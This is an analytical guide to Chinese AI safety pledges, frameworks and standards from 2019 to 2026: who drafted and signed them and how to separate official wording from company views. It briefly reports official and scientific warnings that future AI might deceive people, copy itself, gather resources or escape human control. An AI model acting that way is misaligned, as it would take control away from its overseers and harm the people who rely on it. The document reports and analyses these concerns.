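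The list gives legal names, which can be hard to recognise in translation. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. ByteDance appears only as Beijing Volcano Engine, which sells computing and models to businesses, so it is unclear whether the pledge covers the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu are easier to spot. The rest are Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant, the security company 360, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot and StepFun did not sign.

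Under Commitment I, a firm names a leader responsible for safety, sets up a specialist team, manages risk from development through deployment, and defines its own "realistic" risk baselines. The 2025 revision kept this commitment, and its Chinese text describes the baselines as ones that fit actual needs (符合实际需求), so the firm decides both what it needs and where to set the baselines. Firms also promise "appropriate" safety measures when they open a model. This promise is directly relevant to the release strategies of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but nobody has defined "appropriate".

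In Commitment II, firms promise to test a model before its release or update by having specialists attack it, a practice called red-teaming. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where the firms hope to sell. The list omits cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and no firm promises to publish its results.

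In Commitments III and IV, which cover data and infrastructure, firms pledge to look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it, run penetration tests on their own systems, and prepare for incidents. Chinese law on cybersecurity and data already requires much of this, and outsiders can't see most of the work.

Commitment V is the easiest to check. Firms promise to disclose their safety measures and to explain what a model can do, where it applies and where it fails. They may do so in model documentation or service agreements, so a paragraph in the terms of use might satisfy the commitment.

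Commitment VI comes closest to addressing frontier risk. In it, firms pledge to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and robots, and to publish the findings, but they don't say what they would do if they found problems.

The six commitments contain no deadline and no level of risk at which a firm would hold a model back. They assign oversight to "all stakeholders", so in practice no specific party is responsible, and they state no consequence for a breach. The text is still useful as a list of things to ask a signatory for: the name of the responsible leader, the risk baseline, and the red-team report on the latest model.

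### The 2025 framework and the argument over who signed it

On 26 July 2025 CnAISDA held a session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng, a senior official from the state planning commission, said there that institutions had established CnAISDA with the government's support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. The session ended with the release of the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), Yu Xiaohui, who was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, released it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another institute under the industry ministry.

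The changes from 2024 are small. Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. In the sixth, firms now promise to guard against risks "in frontier fields", a phrase left undefined, and to assess misuse there, but the mention of agents and robots has been removed. A new seventh commits them to international dialogue on safety. English readers may think the subject has widened because the official English title uses "Security and Safety", but the Chinese title still uses the single word anquan, as it did in 2024.

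AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) presented the framework as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A published reply called this highly misleading. It argued that the framework was just AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not signed because the tasks lay in the future. It added that DeepSeek and other large firms had disclosed that same month how they had carried out the original commitments.

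The framework and its announcement support neither account fully. In the opening paragraph, CnAISDA's member institutions "solemnly launch" the framework, and CAICT leads the work. The text and announcement, as IT Home reproduced them, include no list of companies. The charge that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent is therefore weak, because nobody published a list that it could be missing from.

The framework consists of seven commitments, which the launching members call their code of conduct, and assigns no tasks to anyone. The plan is in a separate passage of the announcement, where CAICT says it will work with "signing companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. That phrase could mean the firms that signed in 2024 or firms that would sign the new text later.

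A website that CAICT and AIIA launched around the same time gives limited evidence of who signed. Concordia AI counted 22 signatories on it: the original 17 plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. The site also summarized 43 practices for carrying out the six commitments. The framework has seven, so the site was most likely recording support for the 2024 text. But Concordia AI lists the extra signatories among the changes in the updated version, so a reader could reasonably conclude that all 22 had endorsed it. DeepSeek is among the 22 on either interpretation.

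The reply also overstates disclosure. Concordia AI judged the summaries generic and found no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. The evidence supports only that CAICT and other institutions revised the pledge in July 2025 and that DeepSeek had signed the earlier version. A dated list of the companies that signed the seven-commitment text would justify saying more.

### The agent convention of November 2026

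The state's part is easiest to trace in the newest text, the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development (智能体发展自律公约). On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines, in a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, call for a system of governance that includes "industry self-discipline and self-governance". In July the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations proposed an international initiative on trust, interconnection and interoperability among agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). A forum on the same three subjects released the convention at the Wuzhen summit on 4 November.

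快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a tech news report based on CAICT's own announcement, describes the state-guided coordination behind the convention, each step of which is public. The convention carries out the May guidelines' instruction to strengthen industry self-discipline. The China Federation of Internet Societies, an umbrella body supervised by the Cyberspace Administration, organised the work, and CAICT and the companies drafted the text together.

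However, Alibaba and Tencent helped to found the organisation that now runs the Wuzhen summit, alongside two state internet bodies and the global mobile operators' association, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The convention's clause on interoperability also looks like the work of people with platforms to protect. As Science and Technology Daily quotes it, firms will lower the barriers between agents in an "orderly" way, while respecting intellectual property and negotiating as equals. A company that doesn't want to open its app to a rival's agent could accept those terms.

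The Chinese term is 20 "units" (单位), one of which is CAICT, so the usual description, "20 companies", is slightly inaccurate. Press reports name Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, the security firms Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and 360, and several smaller companies. They also name two ByteDance businesses, Douyin and Volcano Engine. If the two hold separate places, nineteen names are known and ByteDance is counted twice.

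The reported names don't include DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot or StepFun, although DeepSeek and MiniMax had speakers at the same summit the day before. Their absence shouldn't count against them, because much of the convention is about connecting agents to one another and to existing apps and devices, which matters most to companies that own those apps and devices.

The convention is only partly about AI safety. Four of its eight measures are mainly protective, covering a trust system for agents, security, governance and users' rights. The other four aim to build and spread the technology through infrastructure, interoperability, adoption by industry and wider sharing. Under the adoption measure, the founders promise cheap development tools and model applications that other firms can copy, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026).

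The security measure is the most specific. It covers advance risk assessment, monitoring during operation, and automatic cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally, and it names the danger of an agent's behaviour getting out of control (行为失控). The founders will "strive" (努力) to ensure that models and plug-ins come from reliable sources, and will share information about risks. None of the clauses in press reports has a date.

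There isn't much of an enforcement mechanism either. The founders agree to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, but Tianyancha (2026), a company-data firm, points out in a commentary on the tech site DoNews that the convention isn't binding. It suggests checking whether users know what they have authorised an agent to do, whether the system keeps records, and whether somebody can find and stop a faulty operation. Anyone with the product can check at least the first and last of these.

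| | 2019 draft pledge | 2024 commitments | 2025 framework | 2026 agent convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened? | AIIA | AIIA, with CAICT | CnAISDA | China Federation of Internet Societies |
| Who drafted? | AIIA | No named drafter; AIIA and CAICT led | CAICT led | CAICT and the founding companies |
| Who signed? | Nobody at the draft stage | 17 firms; 22 by July 2025 | No list with the text | 20 founding organisations, including CAICT |
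| What, and by when? | General principles; no dates | Six commitments; no dates | Seven commitments; no dates | Eight measures; no dates reported |
| Who checks, and what follows a breach? | "Society"; no penalty | "All stakeholders"; no penalty | "All stakeholders"; CAICT plans disclosure and testing; no penalty | Industry bodies and the public; not binding |

### Two readings of the 2024 pledge

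In January 2025 Singer read the Chinese commitments of 2024 as a sign that Chinese developers were converging with foreign ones. He compared them with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised and companies signed around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and internal structures for safety, sometimes in identical words. Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul, and he hoped that others would follow at the next summit, in Paris.

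MLex (2025) reported that an updated British government document, released days before the Paris summit in February 2025, showed significantly more Chinese companies on the Seoul list, including MiniMax. This is the best evidence for convergence among the firms themselves, because foreign governments wrote the Seoul text and it commits signatories to more than the Chinese commitments do. Signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep severe risks below a set threshold. The Chinese commitments have no such threshold, and Singer suspects this is because the authorities didn't want to look as if they were over-regulating AI.

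The other reading is that the 2024 pledge was mainly a domestic political exercise. The organisers of the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies before that summit, and nearly all of them did not sign. Seven months later, an institute of China's own industry ministry was behind the new pledge, and sixteen firms that had not signed in Seoul signed it. In between, at its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party had called for an AI safety supervision system. The pledge cites no official document, and nobody has shown that it was a response to that call, but a ministry's institute would have had good reason to produce something on the subject.

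Much of the case for this reading is in Singer's own article. He notes that China often launches a home-grown version of an idea, in what he calls "Party-speak", before joining the international one. In 2023, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. He also thinks the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight, which is a reason for firms to sign regardless of what they believe.

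The 2025 text suggests that its drafters had two audiences in mind. In the Chinese version, self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while in the official English version it is key to winning the trust of "the international community". The drafters could have been thinking about both domestic politics and foreign diplomacy.

Shared wording shows that people at CAICT and AIIA had read the Seoul text and found it useful, but not that DeepSeek or Baidu had. To judge one company, a reader needs to see it go beyond the commitments in the state's text, for example by publishing a threshold for stopping development. MiniMax's place on the Seoul list is only modest evidence of this kind, because officials may have encouraged it.

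### Mistakes that are easy to make

Headlines tend to present a pledge's signatories as its authors. 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) describes Huawei, Alibaba and others as jointly resisting the use of agents for algorithmic exploitation and shady business. The companies did help to draft the convention, but the headline doesn't mention that a federation under the internet regulator organised them. In English, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) also leaves out the federation, crediting only CAICT and the companies. It describes the firms as opening their "development pipelines" to oversight, but according to CAICT's announcement they agreed only to accept supervision in general. It would be more accurate to write that Alibaba was one of twenty founding organisations of a convention that the federation organised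 and that Alibaba helped CAICT to draft.

Singer's title, in which DeepSeek and other firms "converge" with Western companies, has the same weakness, though his article is clear about CAICT's role. As far as the public record shows, DeepSeek only signed the 2024 text.

A founding member of a pledge does not necessarily have a safety programme. Deepzero (深演智能), a Hong Kong-listed company that sells AI for business decisions, was one of the twenty founders. Jiemian News's *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Ouyang Chen, as saying that being a founder raises the company's safety practice from its own product standard to part of the industry's common rules. Ouyang lists three features of its agent platform: identity and permission management, limits on what an agent may do, and checks on the content of its output. These features may well exist and work, but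 they are also ordinary selling points for customers in finance and medicine, and the article includes no test of them.

Sometimes a signatory is promising a programme it has not yet built. Lianshang Group was one of the 31 first signatories of the July 2026 pact on personal data, and 凤凰网科技 named it in the headline of its story, *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). Its chief executive, Xu Peng, said the company *would* build a system to protect personal information over the whole life of an agent. A careless summary could imply that Lianshang already has this system.

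An individual's signature should also be read separately from their company's. At the time of the 2025 Shanghai conference, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists warning that future AI might deceive people and escape their control. StepFun was not among the 22 signatories of the official commitments. Zhu's signature is good evidence of what one founder was willing to say in public, but it did not commit the company to anything.

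## Removing the wording that comes from official documents

Once a reader knows who drafted a statement, the next step is to find which of its phrases were already in official use. A company that repeats a phrase from one of Xi Jinping's speeches may believe in it, but it would probably repeat the phrase even if it didn't, so the repetition is poor evidence of what the company believes. The useful part of the statement is what remains after these phrases are removed.

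The steps, working from the Chinese text, are:

1. Collect the official texts that existed on the date of the statement. Leave out anything later, even by a week.
2. Mark every phrase that the statement shares with them. Official formulas tend to be fixed strings of four characters or more, such as 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), so a plain text search catches most of them.
3. Mark wording from foreign texts, above all the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024.
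4. Read what is left, and ask whether the company names a danger, an action or a limit that it could not have copied.

### The official texts

The oldest of the few official texts that matter for frontier risk is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for AI that always stays under human control and for joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, believes the human-control phrase first appeared in ethical norms that advisers to the science ministry published in 2021. The Initiative also lists safety, reliability, controllability and fairness as qualities that AI should improve on. CAICT quotes this list at the start of its December 2024 report on AI risk, and a company that promises the same four qualities in the same order is quoting it too.

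TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put the Initiative into effect, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from the European project SESEC. Most of the risks it lists are everyday ones such as biased output, poisoned data and leaks, but TC260 also raised the possibility that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and that leading companies worked on it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

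Between those two versions, on 26 July 2025, the Chinese government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan lists "secure and controllable" among its principles. Its safety passage covers risk assessment, testing, sorting AI systems into tiers and sharing threat information, and it is milder on frontier risk than TC260's texts.

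The leadership's vocabulary changed in July 2026. On 8 July Xi told a meeting of scientists that AI was an increasingly apparent double-edged sword. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, interprets this as an escalation. On 17 July he spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. He called for AI to be secure, controllable and always under human control, and near the end for constantly improving the measures against loss of control (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at the German think tank MERICS, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had mentioned loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general.

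The conference chair issued a statement the same day, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has the full English text. It is more specific about frontier models than Xi's speech. The chair calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to "advance R&D with prudence", build guardrails into their models and guard against systemic risks. The chair also says that agents should have defined limits on what they may decide and that their actions should be traceable. That call could be aimed mostly at American companies, but a Chinese firm that now promises prudence in research can copy the wording from this statement.

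TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance and brought in research institutes and companies. The framework's preface is a good place to practise the method. Its first sentence is 63 characters on how active AI innovation has become and the opportunities and challenges that brings. The same 63 characters appear in Xi's July speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which is available in Chinese and English. The preface also mentions four "questions of the era", which are the four questions Xi asked in the speech.

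After a reader crosses out the borrowed wording, one passage stands out. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise themselves and improve recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Nothing in Xi's speech is as specific, so the drafters either wrote this warning themselves or took it from another source.

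None of these texts binds a company the way a regulation does. But in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework a ruler that regulators can hold up against a firm. That gives companies a practical reason to use its vocabulary. To catch up on the official requirements of 2025, a reader can start with CAICT's January 2026 blue book, which summarizes them for industry.

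### Formulas that come in pairs

Many official formulas have two halves, so quoting only one half is misleading. In his July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source, then immediately for strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Some foreign observers took the call to encourage open source as proof that China had settled on open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read only half of the message. Webster traces the pairing to Xi's 2014 declaration that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a ...". Under the 2023 regulation on generative AI, the state places equal emphasis on the two. On Webster's reading, the government knows that development and security can conflict, insists on having both, and has not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

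The line on open source also predates the language models people now apply it to. Webster finds the phrase in the national AI plan of 2017. Sheehan finds a very similar line in the 2023 Initiative and reads the speech as restating it. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to open release.

A reader therefore learns nothing about a company from its statement that it values development and safety equally. The reader learns more if the company departs from the formula by ranking the two or saying what it gave up for one of them. Ranking them is hard to do in China, and TC260 itself avoids it. In the principles of version 3.0, the committee keeps the equal emphasis, calls innovation the first priority (第一要务), and calls preventing risk both the starting point and the goal.

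A company can reveal more by quoting only part of an official formula. On the day of Xi's speech, Xu Li, the chief executive of the AI company SenseTime, told the state-owned newspaper Global Times that the remarks had deeply inspired him. According to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, he quoted Xi on openness and solidarity, then said that SenseTime aimed to take more of its technology, products and training to more countries. Without the borrowed phrases, this is a sales plan. Of Xi's four points, Xu picked the two that suit an exporter and left out the one about risk. The interview says little about SenseTime's safety work, because the reporters were writing about international cooperation and chose which of his sentences to print, but it isn't evidence of concern about safety either.

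### What three Chinese firms signed in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are the foreign text Chinese drafters are most likely to have used. Companies that sign them promise to assess the risks of their most capable models throughout development and use, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promise to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they can't. Signatories must publish how they meet these commitments. The text also lists good practices, including red-teaming, reporting what models can and cannot do, and using AI on the world's greatest challenges.

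Three Chinese companies have signed. Zhipu was one of the original sixteen signatories in May 2024, and MLex reported on 7 February 2025 that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic. All three Chinese companies had also signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024.

Readers have so far learned little about Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from their signing in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies. The list includes Nvidia, Magic, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, but none of these three. It might be missing a policy that one of them published later, or only in Chinese. Still, publishing a policy was the part of the Seoul promise that outsiders could most easily check.

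### Coding the commitments of December 2024

The text that seventeen Chinese firms signed in December 2024 is short enough to code completely. The China AI Industry Alliance text contains 21 separate promises, if a reader splits it wherever a new action begins and leaves out the preamble. Each promise can then go into the first of four categories that it fits:

- **Law**, if a Chinese law or regulation in force at the time already required it. The main ones are the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 measures on generative AI.
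- **Guidance**, if it was in the 2023 Initiative or TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which came out three months before the pledge.
- **Seoul**, if it was in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **None**, if it was in none of these.

How much wording to remove depends on what counts as a match with an official document. Under a loose standard, any earlier text on the same subject counts, while a strict standard requires the same action applied to the same thing.

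| Commitment | Promise | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Name a leader for AI safety | Law | Seoul |
| I | Set up a specialist team | Law | Law |
| I | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Guidance | None |
| I | Take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects | None | None |
| I | Manage risk from development through deployment | Guidance | Guidance |
| I | Set out how the firm finds and reduces risks | Guidance | Seoul |
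| II | Red-team models before release or update | Law | Seoul |
| II | Test large models' understanding, reasoning and decisions | Guidance | None |
| II | Test them in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Guidance | None |
| III | Detect and deal with poisoned training data | Law | Guidance |
| III | Encrypt operational data and control access | Law | Law |
| III | Stop models from giving out protected data | Law | Law |
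| IV | Monitor and protect software and hardware | Law | Law |
| IV | Run penetration tests and report flaws | Law | Law |
| IV | Prepare for incidents | Law | Law |
| V | Disclose safety measures | Guidance | Seoul |
| V | Explain capabilities, uses and limits | Law | Guidance |
| V | Tell the public about risks, for example in service terms | Guidance | Guidance |
| VI | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Guidance | None |
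| VI | Publish the findings | Guidance | None |
| VI | Build AI for good and help with society's problems | Guidance | Guidance |

The generous coding assigns ten promises to law, ten to guidance, zero to Seoul and one to none of the three. The strict coding assigns six to law, five to guidance, four to Seoul and six to none of the three.

Red-teaming shows why the two differ so much. A generous coder counts it as coming from law because the 2023 measures require security assessments, but those are mostly about political content, while the Seoul text mentions red-teaming explicitly. The promise to name a leader is similar, since the Cybersecurity Law requires someone responsible for network security, while under the Seoul text, firms are to assign responsibility for AI safety in particular. Version 1.0 of the framework covers bias and the possibility of uncontrollable AI, but according to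 Wen, the risks of agents and robots were not set out separately until version 3.0.

Between one and six of the 21 promises were new in December 2024, and at least six only repeated the law. These counts are not exact because some of the classifications are debatable, and a second coder would probably change a few.

The order of the categories also matters, because the coder checks Chinese guidance before Seoul and counts any promise that appears in both as Chinese. If a strict coder checks Seoul first, three more promises move to Seoul: managing risk throughout a model's life, explaining its capabilities and limits, and helping with society's problems. Seoul then accounts for seven promises and Chinese guidance for two. This gives some support to Singer's view that the Seoul text inspired the Chinese one. CAICT, whose staff were behind the pledge, also wrote in its risk report that month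 that it had drawn widely on international experience.

Of the six promises that remain under the strict coding, the one about open-source projects is the most interesting. None of the earlier texts asked developers to take safety measures when they release a model openly, and several signatories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, depend on open release. The drafters seem to have added this promise deliberately. The promise to test models in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law is also new, but it fits the industry ministry's interest in getting firms to adopt AI.

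The wording that remains still doesn't show what Alibaba or DeepSeek thinks. All seventeen firms signed the same text, and the remaining words are those of whoever drafted it, who may well have worked at CAICT. Removing official wording from a joint text separates old state wording from new wording. This method can isolate a company's own view only in something that company wrote or said alone.

### Why "loss of control" tells more than "secure and controllable"

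"Controllable" (可控) has been used in Chinese AI policy for so long that it has several meanings. Sheehan says that in the 2010s it vaguely meant state control of the technology, that explicit discussion of humans losing control of AI began in the early 2020s, and that officials now also use the term when discussing industrial machinery. Arcesati says it can also refer to cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A company that promises "secure and controllable" AI could therefore mean that it buys Chinese chips.

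"Loss of control" (失控) is narrower, although Sheehan warns that it too can refer to an industrial system going wrong. It is also a less comfortable phrase for a company, because it describes something the company's own product might do.

The phrase "loss of control" is more unusual from some speakers than from others. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. A company that talked about loss of control in those years was therefore less likely to be copying them, and sounded closer to Andrew Yao's warning at the 2024 World AI Conference.

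The arithmetic used earlier for pledges shows how much this can matter, again with invented numbers. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm takes frontier risk seriously. Suppose also that 80% of serious firms mention loss of control, but only 20% of the others do. If the firm mentions it, the estimate rises to about 63%. If it only says "secure and controllable", which both kinds of firm would use equally often, the estimate stays at 30%.

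A company's statement about AI escaping control is weaker evidence of concern if it dates from 17 July 2026 or later. Before then, a company could find support for such a statement in TC260's frameworks but not in any known remark by Xi about AI. Since then it has been able to quote Xi, and since September it has also been able to cite version 3.0 of the framework, which makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles. If 60% of unconcerned firms now use the phrase, hearing it raises the estimated chance that a company is concerned only from 30% to 36%. In Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), the two guests, both China specialists, describe a similar shift in Chinese discussion of AI risk, from bias and deepfakes towards loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

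In recent statements, the detail therefore matters more than the phrase. Scientists at an international dialogue in London in April 2026, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, signed a warning about AI-driven attacks. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they wrote that within a year, on current trends, groups outside government with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now. The warning includes an attacker, an ability and a timeframe, and no official formula contains all three. A company that writes this specifically about its own models has almost certainly thought about them.

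The same caution applies to other phrases that sound like AI safety terms used abroad. Xi called in July for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mostly with content, and gave some attention to data, cyberattacks and tampering with models. A firm that promises an "emergency response mechanism" could be referring to a plan for handling chatbot output that insults the Party.

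### Where the method goes wrong

A company that borrows official wording may still mean it. Sheehan writes that people across the Chinese system will use Xi's words to advance their own goals, and that linking their goals to those words helps with everything from fights over regulation to grant applications. The head of a safety team at an AI company has the same incentive. Quoting Xi on loss of control may be the best way to get computing time for tests that the team wanted anyway. In that case, crossing out the quotation would remove evidence of a real programme, so a reader should treat official wording as uninformative rather than as a sign of indifference. The next year's publications may show whether money or staff followed.

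Official documents can also take wording from companies. Companies helped write the second and third versions of TC260's framework, so a phrase that a firm shares with the framework may have started at the firm. The firm's record on standards committees can sometimes show whether it did.

Crossing out official phrases doesn't show what a text leaves out, which may matter more than anything in it. A reader also has to list what the foreign text contains and check whether the Chinese one has it. The December 2024 commitments, for instance, lack the most demanding promise in the Seoul text, which is to hold back a model that the firm can't make safe. The omission means little for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which have made the promise elsewhere. The other fourteen signatories have not made it in either text, though a firm can hardly add a clause to a pledge that a ministry's institute is circulating.

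Silence in a speech or an interview is even weaker evidence. With the same invented percentages, the estimate for a firm that never mentioned loss of control would drop from 30% to about 10%, which is far too large a change to base on an engineer's two minutes on a panel about open source. Silence becomes meaningful evidence when the subject was under discussion, for instance in a long policy document on the risks of the firm's own models.

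Finally, translation can create or hide a match with official wording. In July Xi asked how people can guarantee anquan (安全) when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation uses "security", while the version edited by the newsletter Sinocism uses "safety". Elsewhere, the official English translates 安全可控 as "safe, secure and controllable", using two words for 安全. An English-speaking reader might take "safe" there as a separate promise about accidents.

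Small changes in a verb can matter too. In a summary published with Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Chinese framework warns that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend. The Chinese wording (已显现出) means that AI already shows one, which is a much stronger claim for a committee under the internet regulator to put in writing.

Official translations are inconsistent even within one document. TC260 uses the same Chinese term (衍生安全风险) for the risks that AI causes in society and for the measures against them. The English half of version 3.0 uses "secondary" in the heading for the risks and "derivative" in the heading for the measures. Anyone who has only the English needs to search for both words.

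## What the firms' work on standards shows

Chinese standards list the organisations that drafted them, so a reader can often find out whether a company that shares TC260's wording helped write it. Finding out why the company took part and what it changed is harder.

### How TC260 makes a standard

The main example is the security standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. TC260 released a first draft on 11 October 2023 and closed comments two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In February 2024 it issued the text as a technical document, a lighter format that needs no open call for drafters. SESEC attributes the choice of format to urgency. Before the February release, the main drafters answered questions from Chinese and foreign firms in closed sessions and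 took comments by email.

A national standard involves more steps. The body that proposes one must openly invite organisations to join the drafting group. TC260 proposed this standard itself and issued its invitation when it released the technical document. On 28 April 2024 it briefed companies on the draft and encouraged them to try it out, according to SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*. A draft for public comment followed in May, with comments due by 22 July according to Finadium. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, which issue national standards, published the final text on 25 April 2025, six months before it took effect.

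Membership in TC260's working group on AI security standards is weak evidence on its own, because joining is not hard. When TC260 invited applications in March 2026, any company, university or research institute could apply if it was registered in China, worked in a related field and accepted the rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026).

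The standard is "recommended", like all twelve national AI security standards that TC260 had published by early 2025, according to SESEC (2025), but in practice companies need it for their filings.

### Other committees and association standards

The industry ministry has its own channels for standards work. Its plan for an AI standards committee puts the secretariat at CAICT and reserves seats for companies. Four of the committee's five areas are about building and running AI, and the fifth is safety governance. A company's name on one of the committee's standards is therefore more likely to reflect its products than its views on risk. The ministry's work also overlaps with TC260's, since an institute under the ministry is listed first among the drafters of TC260's generative AI standard.

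Trade bodies issue association standards (团体标准), and a company can start one itself. The video platform Kuaishou led a guide to intellectual property in generative AI under the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce. Its drafting notes list 39 organisations, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and six law firms. By contrast, a single company, 中网华信, proposed and drafted a specification for AI safety control systems. According to the specification's notes, the company started work on 5 November 2024 and had a draft by 24 November.

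Organisers sometimes recruit companies by offering them a place on the list of drafters. BestHub's *China Launches First Generative AI Product Compliance Standard* reproduces one such offer. A company that says it "drafted a standard" may mean anything from a national standard to an association standard, so the first thing to check is who issued it. National standards have the prefix GB, and association standards have the prefix T/.

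### What the 2025 standard requires

The English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official public values. These include inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

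The standard sets numerical limits for much of this:

- Developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".
- At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- The bank of test questions should have at least 2,000 entries, with monthly updates.
- The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of those it ought to answer.

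The last two figures come from an appendix of reference methods, which also calls for at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk but only 20 on each of the others.

The 90% rule applies to the model's own output, before any filter, so a company can't meet it just by adding a keyword blocker to its app. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, which probably helps explain why some open Chinese models keep to official positions even when people run them outside China.

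Under the rule on refusals, a model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses to discuss these subjects fails, so the safe course for a developer is to train it to give the official answer.

The standard does not include sample questions, but a body that played a key part in drafting it helped write a set, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. China Media Project, a research group, examined the set and found that in it, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, discussing Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art as extremism.

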